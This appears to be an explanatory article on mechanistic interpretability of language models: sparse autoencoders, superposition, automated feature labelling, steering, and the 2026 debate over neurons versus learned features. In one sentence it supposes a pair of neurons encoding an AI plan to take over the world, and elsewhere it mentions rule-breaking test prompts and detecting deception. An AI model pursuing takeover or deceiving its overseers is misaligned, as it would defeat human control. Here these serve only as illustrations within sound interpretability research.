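# Can feature-level analysis make large language models less of a black box, and what counts as an explanation?

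## Why language models are called black boxes, and how features are extracted from them

Feature-level analysis is a way of studying large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers break the numbers a model computes internally into smaller units called features. They label each feature in human terms, such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and turn features up or down to see how the model's text changes. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the parts and processes inside it. The method took its present form in 2023, and researchers disagree about what it has achieved. Some think it makes language models understandable and controllable. Others think the labels mislead, the features are products of the method, or useful tools matter more than full understanding.

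### What "black box" means

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose way of getting from one to the other they do not understand. Language models are called black boxes even though their developers have every number inside them on file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a reversal of ordinary science. Researchers know a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its design in advance, can compute its output for any input, and can change any internal value to any precision, but they still do not understand the model as a whole. A biologist in the same position would know every reaction in every cell of the body without understanding how the body works.

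The gap exists because a language model learns its rules in training instead of having people write them. Training changes millions or billions of weights in small steps, each of which makes the model slightly better at its task. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a short 2023 statement from the company that develops Claude, acknowledges that its researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it produces the behaviour they see. If a model gets a date wrong, an engineer can print every multiplication that led to the answer, but the printout would run to billions of lines, none of them labelled as relating to a date.

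Engineers can also repeat a run exactly, with some work, so randomness does not make a language model a black box. Chatbots often give different answers to the same prompt, mostly because the software draws each next word at random from the model's probabilities. Some variation remains when engineers switch off the random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the remaining variation arises because servers process varying numbers of requests together, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The lab rewrote the routines responsible and got bit-for-bit identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights, but the model ran considerably slower.

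"Black box" is also commonly used for models whose developers keep the weights private, as in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026). *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses the work of Cynthia Rudin, who distinguishes models that are opaque because a company owns them from models that are too complex for anyone to follow. Publishing the weights removes only the first kind of opacity. Feature analysis tries to reduce the second. It studies the trained model and its outputs, not the learning process, whose opacity *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

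According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), some linguists and cognitive scientists have responded to the black-box problem by rejecting ever larger networks in favour of smaller, more interpretable ones. Feature analysts instead study large networks as they are and look for better units to describe them.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer recomputes the list using its weights and information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. In many layers, the numbers in that list are the outputs of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results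 and applies a simple rule to the sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Some neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to explain the model neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study that much of the later work builds on, examined a small language model with 512 neurons in a single layer. One neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. An observer learns very little from seeing that such a neuron is active, and would learn far more from a monosemantic unit, which responds to only one concept.

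Researchers therefore look for concepts in combinations of neurons. An activation with 512 entries is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the neurons, which can be large for one neuron and small or negative for another. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, and the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. The best-known illustration is a 2013 result in which the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", was close to the vector for "queen" (described in Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*).

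Bricken and colleagues found a direction of this kind for Arabic script, to which 27 neurons contribute appreciably. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic is only a small part of that mixture, so someone examining the model one neuron at a time would have missed the direction.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a 512-dimensional space for only 512, so a network that represents more concepts than that in such a space must let some directions overlap. Reading one concept then picks up traces of others, which researchers call interference.

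The dot product measures the overlap between two directions: multiply their entries pair by pair and add up the results. For directions of length 1, a dot product of 0 means a right angle, and 1 means that the directions coincide. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give the smallest overlap that the worst-placed pair can have when n directions share m dimensions:

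√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The formula gives 0.5 for three directions in a plane, which is a lot of interference, but only about 0.04 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. These values are lower limits, which training may not reach, but they show how much more room a large space offers.

Interference also does less harm when concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most text. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' model. Two concepts that rare will seldom appear on the same token, so their directions can overlap and rarely cause confusion.

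An Anthropic team demonstrated superposition in very small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The networks arranged their directions in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The team wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as a simple counterexample from Shi and colleagues shows. If two concepts start at right angles, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap.

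Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models they had built to make superposition impossible. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. The model's prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron is active in only one situation and about 0.7 if it is active in two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from superposition, so the superposition hypothesis remains open to challenge.

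### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer holds many concepts in overlapping directions, a researcher has to find those directions and work out which are present in a given activation. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild each of the language model's activations from a few features out of a very large set. Training the SAE does not change the language model. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations.

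The encoder comes first. It takes an activation h and computes a code

z = f(h)

where f multiplies h by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies ReLU. The code has one entry per feature and usually far more entries than h, nearly all of them zero. For their 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues tried codes of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

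The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the SAE's dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's entry in z, sums the results and adds a constant vector b to get ĥ. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the decoder fails to rebuild.

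Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make a loss as small as possible on average. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common form:

loss = ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ·Ω(z)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. In the right-hand term, Ω(z) grows with activity in the code. For Ω(z), Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. The researcher chooses λ, and a higher value gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. For example, a TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries for each activation.

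This loss has no term for concepts or for what the language model writes, so training selects whatever directions rebuild the activations with a low loss. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, so it does not measure how many concepts a model has. Shi and colleagues report dictionaries of 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude features were ever active. They prefer the word "latents" for the extracted units because it has yet to be established that the units match anything the model uses.

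### A worked example in two dimensions

The arithmetic is small enough to do by hand for an imaginary layer with two neurons and three concepts. Give the concepts directions of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the other two:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−1/2, √3/2)

d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose an SAE has found these directions as the columns of D, and that b is zero. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies ReLU.

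| Activation | Dot products with d1, d2, d3 | Code after ReLU | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·d1 = (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| d1 + d2 = (1/2, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1/4, √3/4) |
| d1 + d2 + d3 = (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only the d1 concept is present, at strength 2, the overlap between directions produces two false readings of −1. ReLU sets both to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. Shi and colleagues note that this works for any one of the three concepts at any strength. Three concepts therefore fit into two dimensions without loss, as long as no two occur together.

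When d1 and d2 are both present at strength 1, the right code would be (1, 1, 0). But each reading is only 0.5, because each direction contributes 1 to its own reading and subtracts 0.5 from the other's. The decoder therefore returns half of the vector, and the missing half is reconstruction error, with a squared length of 0.25. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but break the earlier one, since 2·d1 would then give the code (4, 0, 0). When all three concepts are equally present, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty text.

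This matters less when concepts are sparse. If each concept occurs independently on 1 percent of tokens, then about 1 percent of the tokens with any of the three concepts have more than one. If each occurs on half of all tokens, the share rises to 57 percent, and the encoder is wrong on most of these tokens.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red made of one third red alone is at the same point of the plane as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If mixtures may contain at most two of the colours, only one mixture produces each point. The activation d1 + d2 therefore determines the code (1, 1, 0), which a slower method that searched through sparse codes could find but the simple encoder misses. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a simple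 encoder because they worried that a stronger method might recover information from the activations that the language model cannot access.

In this example, the three directions add up to zero, so the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) with the same squared error from the codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10). The sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the entries, is lowest for (2, 0, 0). However, it also makes the learned strengths a little too low. With λ at 0.2, the exact code has a loss of 0.40, while the slightly weaker code (1.9, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.39. Researchers have since designed SAEs that compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, which largely removes this bias.

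A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and several concepts are present on almost every token. The directions overlap less than in the small example, and a small negative constant in the encoder lets ReLU remove faint positive interference as well as negative interference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for suitably spread-out directions, an encoder of this type identifies exactly which concepts are present with high probability. This holds as long as the number of concepts present at once is at most roughly the number of neurons divided by the logarithm of the total number of concepts. The proof assumes that the directions are known and that every concept is either on or off. An SAE has to learn its directions from the activations, and a good reconstruction does not show that it has found the directions the model uses.

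### Labelling the features

A trained SAE yields directions that are numbered but not named, and a dictionary with millions of them is too large for people to read through. Researchers therefore use automated labelling, in which a language model writes a description of each feature from texts that activate it. Each description then gets a score for how well it predicts the feature's activation on other texts. Researchers first applied this technique to single neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, and reported that people wrote better ones.

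In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to describe sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They ran a sample of 10 million tokens through the model under study and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed 40 passages of 32 tokens to another model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked it for a short description. One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression", and Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

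In the original scoring method, simulation, a language model is given only the label and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token in new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues object that simulation usually covers only passages where the feature is active, although a feature is inactive almost everywhere. They propose two cheaper tests that include inactive passages. Detection tests whether the scoring model can predict if a passage activates the feature. Fuzzing tests whether it can classify the tokens marked in a passage as correctly or incorrectly marked. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Writing a million labels cost about $200. Detection scores for 100,000 features cost about $590, compared with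 $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation using the same scoring model.

These scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, though a label can fit the strongest activations and miss weaker ones. Ronge and colleagues stress that the procedure uses only the texts that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output. To study that effect, a researcher has to intervene by changing an internal value while the model runs and observing the result.

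### Steering, and three claims to keep apart

Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature or direction to change the model's output. The researcher sets the feature's entry in the code to a chosen value, puts the altered activation back into the model, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment that Ronge and colleagues describe, researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model advised walking, but when researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest normal value, it advised walking across the bridge.

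People can draw several conclusions from a demonstration like this. Ronge and colleagues observe that in Anthropic's work, successful steering serves both as a safety tool and as confirmation that a label was right. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that finding a meaningful feature, describing a mechanism faithfully and building a useful tool are different achievements, and that each needs its own tests.

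Researchers can label a feature "coffee" if it is active on text about coffee and inactive on other text. They can use it to explain a behaviour, such as recommending espresso, if that feature and the others in their account produced the recommendation when the model ran normally. They can use it to control the model if turning it down reliably stops the model from talking about coffee and changes nothing else. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee meeting the others. A label may fit a feature perfectly even if no later layer uses the feature. Steering may work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, and researchers who correctly identify the mechanism behind a behaviour may still lack a reliable way to change it.

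## The case that networks become understandable when broken into parts

Optimists about feature analysis believe that a trained network consists of parts, that a person can describe what each part does, and that researchers can use these parts to work out why the network behaves as it does. They disagree about what the parts are. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's researchers took them to be learned features, which a second network has to extract. Since October 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an American interpretability startup, have argued that the parts are the network's neurons, and that the field gave up on neurons too early.

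### Learned features in a small model and a large one

The evidence for learned features began with the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues analyzed in 2023. Besides the Arabic-script feature, the team found features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. To test whether features were easier to understand than neurons, one team member scored a sample of both from 0 to 14 without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

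Anthropic concluded that the main obstacle to interpreting large language models was now engineering, not science. This was a bold conclusion to draw from a model with a single layer, and the company's researchers set out to test it on a commercial model.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) describes three dictionaries trained on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many of the features were general. One was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and also on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Other features stood for abstract things, such as bugs in computer code or keeping a secret.

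The team then set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually explained that it had none, but now it replied that it was the bridge. The altered model brought up the bridge even when it was irrelevant, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026). This impressed people with good reason. Nobody had programmed the SAE to look for bridges, and the label came only from the inputs that activated the feature, yet it also predicted how amplifying the feature would change the output.

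The Anthropic team listed several limitations of its work. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. They expected that extracting a complete set of features would take far more computing power than Anthropic had used to train Claude. They also acknowledged that a list of features does not explain how the model computes with them. Anthropic later tried to address this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another. The team had also not yet shown that this work made a model safer.

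The optimism of 2023 faded fairly quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers as "confused and miserable" by 2024–2025, after teams that analysed the same model had produced different maps of it. Hopes rose again in 2026, and much of the excitement was about neurons.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata played a major part in persuading the field that studying individual neurons was not a useful way to understand networks. He was an author of the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which presented an image-recognition neuron as an example of unrelated concepts sharing one unit, and he started the 2023 OpenAI project that labelled every neuron in GPT-2. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, reversed much of his position in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. The essay proposes,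 as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that they can study a network without first training a second one to untangle it.

Cammarata began with the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It belongs to InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. He had looked at the images that activate it most strongly hundreds of times, but had never spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common. When he did, he saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car from certain angles. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after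 all* reports that it stays inactive for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit, or group of connected neurons, that seemed to show superposition in progress. A car neuron passed its signal to a set of dog neurons, and the paper interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons that later neurons could read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

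In his most persuasive experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that others had since invented to help deep layers learn. He now rates 99–100 percent of the new network's last-layer neurons as easily interpretable.

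Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should start to combine unrelated things. Instead, the small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars of many kinds, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because InceptionV1 only sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, while a language model handles nearly everything people write about.

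For language models, Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's history makes the connection obvious, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined a spelling pattern and a phrase about home improvement at random.

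Sometimes the inputs that activate a neuron are connected in a way the observer cannot read. In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, thezvi quotes Cammarata on a neuron in a frontier model that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on encoded web addresses. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

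After enough cases like this, Cammarata stopped thinking of neurons as nouns. In a passage reproduced in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he compares them to control flow, the part of a computer program that determines which instructions run next. On this view, the important thing about a neuron is what it "lets through and what it keeps out".

Concepts can come to share a neuron in more than two ways, however. Cammarata contrasts generalization with superposition, but neither explains the on-off neuron that Bricken and colleagues used as an example. Evidence against superposition therefore does not necessarily show that everything a neuron responds to belongs together.

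### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4 percent. The 90 percent figure attracted the most attention.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. The older neurons with ReLU have only a positive end, but most current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers together. For an input x, such a neuron computes

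g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = σ(g) · u

where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU that barely changes large positive numbers and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector, w_down, to the model's activation. With g = 3 and u = 2, a is about 5.7. With g = 3 and u = −2, it is about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts the vector that it added before. With g = −3 the gate is nearly closed, and a is only about 0.3 in size.

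Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain why it makes sense to treat the two ends as separate units. When the gate is wide open, a is roughly g · u, which equals

((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

The strongest positive activations therefore need a large g + u, and the strongest negative ones need a large g − u. These correspond to two nearly perpendicular input directions, so the inputs that make a neuron strongly positive can be unrelated to those that make it strongly negative. But counting each pole separately also makes the result look tidier. A neuron that responded to tax law at one pole and birdsong at the other would count as two clean poles, but as a polysemantic neuron if counted whole.

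The headlines compared the 90 percent with 1.7 percent, the share of GPT-2 neurons that Cammarata's OpenAI project found interpretable in 2023 by its most generous measure. The percentages in circulation do not all measure the same thing:

| Network | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Neurons with just one main meaning, from a random 500 | about 70% |
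| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Retrained InceptionV1, in 2026 | Easily interpretable neurons in the last layer | 99–100% |

The 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out. They come from different models, count different units and apply different standards. The 2023 project relied on simulation scores, which can be low even for a neuron that responds to only one thing, because its label may be poor. Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL, which Hindustan Times reports, is more informative because it holds the model fixed. With 500 neurons, the 70 percent figure has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so chance cannot explain the difference. Better tools explain some of it and a more lenient standard explains the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

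Cammarata warns against relying on a single score, because the share of neurons with one job depends heavily on how weak an activation the auditor considers. He describes a neuron for Donald Trump that is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people around Trump, and one for the Titanic that is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Each could be counted as having one job or several. He had removed the numbers from a draft, but put them back because early readers felt lost without them. When he looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

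His tools also erred in the other direction. One classified the Titanic neuron as having unrelated functions because it analyzed only the text before each activation. It missed that the neuron often activated just before the word "boat".

### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

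In a sympathetic account in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that is active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks random until one learns that everything on it comes from Italy. Ball wants to show that a network may group things in ways people overlook. But a clever reader, or a language model told to find a common theme, could come up with one for almost any list. If the neuron is inactive on other Italian products, such as wine and shoes, then "made in Italy" describes the list without explaining what activates the neuron.

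Researchers can guard against this by testing a label on inputs that weren't used to write it. The V-shape label has some support of this kind, since it accounts for the pool table and the bullet train as well as the inhibition by round shapes. But HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This claim is weaker than calling the neuron a V-shape detector. Knowing about V shapes would be enough to predict the neuron's activity if any V activated it, but if cats and cars have a special status, an observer needs to know about them too, and the neuron starts to look like one with several related meanings.

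Cammarata thinks researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because those meanings are similar within the network. In his view, a neuron looks polysemantic largely because the observer has not yet found a good explanation for it. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the observer of an unexplained neuron has not looked hard enough. The hypothesis needs a limit on how complicated a description can be and still count as unifying.

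Nanda also objects that partly understanding what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, which would be true even if every neuron had a perfect label. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The neurons of GPT-2 XL alone form about 47 billion pairs, too many for anyone to inspect one at a time.

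Cammarata expects a network to get easier to understand as researchers explain more of its neurons. Each explained neuron narrows down what the neurons connected to it can be doing, as a solved crossword clue narrows down the answers that cross it. Larger models should help too, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He suggests that explaining the whole network may be easier than picking out a fuzzy concept such as deception from a pool of neurons nobody understands. He also raises the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels it "highly speculative" in the extracts that thezvi quotes. A crossword's setter makes sure that the answers fit together, and only a nearly complete map of a network could show whether its neurons help researchers in the same way.

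Reactions differed partly by profession. Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that this might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, and a colleague who posts as roon thought it might come to be seen as a major moment in science. One observer quoted by thezvi noticed that the people celebrating were mostly OpenAI staff from outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers were calling the essay fine. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

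### The companion paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical paper on the language-model experiments that was promised in the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token.

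Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the argument about what counts as one concept. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later parts of the network use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it have a common theme. They group activations that work in the same way into a "mode". A majority of neurons have either a single mode or one with a far greater causal effect than the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more modest position than the title of their essay suggests.

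Strong activations are the easiest to label, but those labels would explain very little if the model's output depended mostly on weak ones. To test this, the team removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the experts on each pass through the model. The model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent. That is good evidence that the model relies mostly on strong activations for ordinary text. However, an average over ordinary text can hide a large increase in error on rare cases, and safety researchers often most want to explain rare behaviour.

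Given only a neuron's label, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test. Hardly any random passage mentions Colorado, so even a vague label for a Colorado neuron would pass. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. A more demanding experiment switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had predicted from the label, token by token. This undid 73 percent of the damage that the method could possibly undo. Language models also used the labels to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

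All of these numbers depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody anticipated, so a theory of neurons should be judged by how well it works in them. The post suggests testing with gibberish, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and puzzles with new patterns the model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should give researchers a better prediction of what the model will do than they could make by reading the prompt.

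Support for neurons also came from inside Anthropic, which had done most to popularise learned features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the company's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, is active on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the Gospels. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's existing automated label does not mention John.

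Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still contribute different concepts on different occasions, and knowing that it promotes "John" does not reveal when it will do so. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

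### Where features and neurons conflict

Supporters of learned features and supporters of neurons both divide a layer's work into units that each contribute a fixed vector. Both groups have language models write most of the units' labels, and they test units by switching them off or turning them up. They also agree that a person could eventually understand what the units do together.

The two views of superposition cannot both be right. If superposition is common, studying single neurons will not separate the concepts, and a dictionary is necessary. If the network is already in order, as Cammarata thinks, a dictionary is an approximation that takes a lot of work and draws attention away from the network's actual structure. Each side also has an example that the other needs to explain. No single neuron in the one-layer model matched the Arabic-script feature, but InceptionV1 became readable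 without a dictionary.

Some of the conflict disappears because many learned features closely match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder learns to reproduce what a layer of neurons does to its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers looked for features that read from and write to almost the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these features account for more than half of all feature activations. They were also much more likely than other features to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

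Well-known results first obtained with learned features also have neuron versions. Anthropic found features in a Claude model that track the position in a line of text and help determine when the model starts a new line. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features of this kind follow a single neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects.

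In direct comparisons, neither neurons nor transcoder features are better on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in a layer and added a simple trained correction. This matched the full model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although transcoders reconstructed the layer's output better. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned features, but across their full range they were noticeably harder. This fits Cammarata's warning about weak activations and shows that his 90 percent figure depends heavily on his choice of cutoff. Neurons that match a transcoder feature are common only from about the middle of the network onwards, possibly because neurons in early layers are more polysemantic.

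Learned features also captured some concepts that individual neurons did not. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the team looked for a unit whose strongest activation fell on that phrase. They found one among the transcoder's features for 75.6 percent of the phrases, and among the neurons for almost none. In another test, they had Gemma 3 4B translate the Russian word for "red." No single neuron stood for red, but three polysemantic neurons were active together. The transcoder had combined two to four such neurons at a time into features that responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity that a dictionary can resolve, though they are unsure whether the model itself represents "red" the way the transcoder does.

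## The case that feature analysis does not make models understandable

Some researchers doubt that labelling enough of a model's parts well would let people understand the whole model, whether the parts are neurons or learned features. Supporters of both approaches expect that it would, but the skeptics mostly point to problems that better tools would not solve. They argue that even an accurate dictionary could leave out much of what a model does, or be too long for anyone to use.

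### Computation without features

Lewis Smith, who was then working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that many research plans rest on an unstated assumption, which he called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a model computes with is a direction in its activations, and that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can grasp without studying the rest of the model. If both claims were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the model completely, and a developer could check the model for danger by reading through the dictionary. Smith thinks there is good evidence that models represent many concepts as directions, but examples like the Golden Gate Bridge feature don't show that everything a model computes with is a direction.

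Even if a language model computes with directions, some of them may not have a meaning that people can recognize. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter to track the repetitions. If a language model had a direction for such a counter, the direction would have a precise job but might not correspond to anything in the model's input or output text. A researcher who read the passages that activated it would probably find nothing in common among them. Even a correct label can leave the explanation incomplete. The Arabic-script feature might respond only to the characters, or it might also depend on grammar, and researchers would have to trace its inputs to find out which.

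Smith argues against the claim about directions using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess player may consult a mental picture of the board, but must then use it to choose a move. If that choice needed another picture, the process would never end, so at some point the player must simply respond in the right way. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it ranks one move above another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. The program stores the ranking, but it may not store the reason anywhere.

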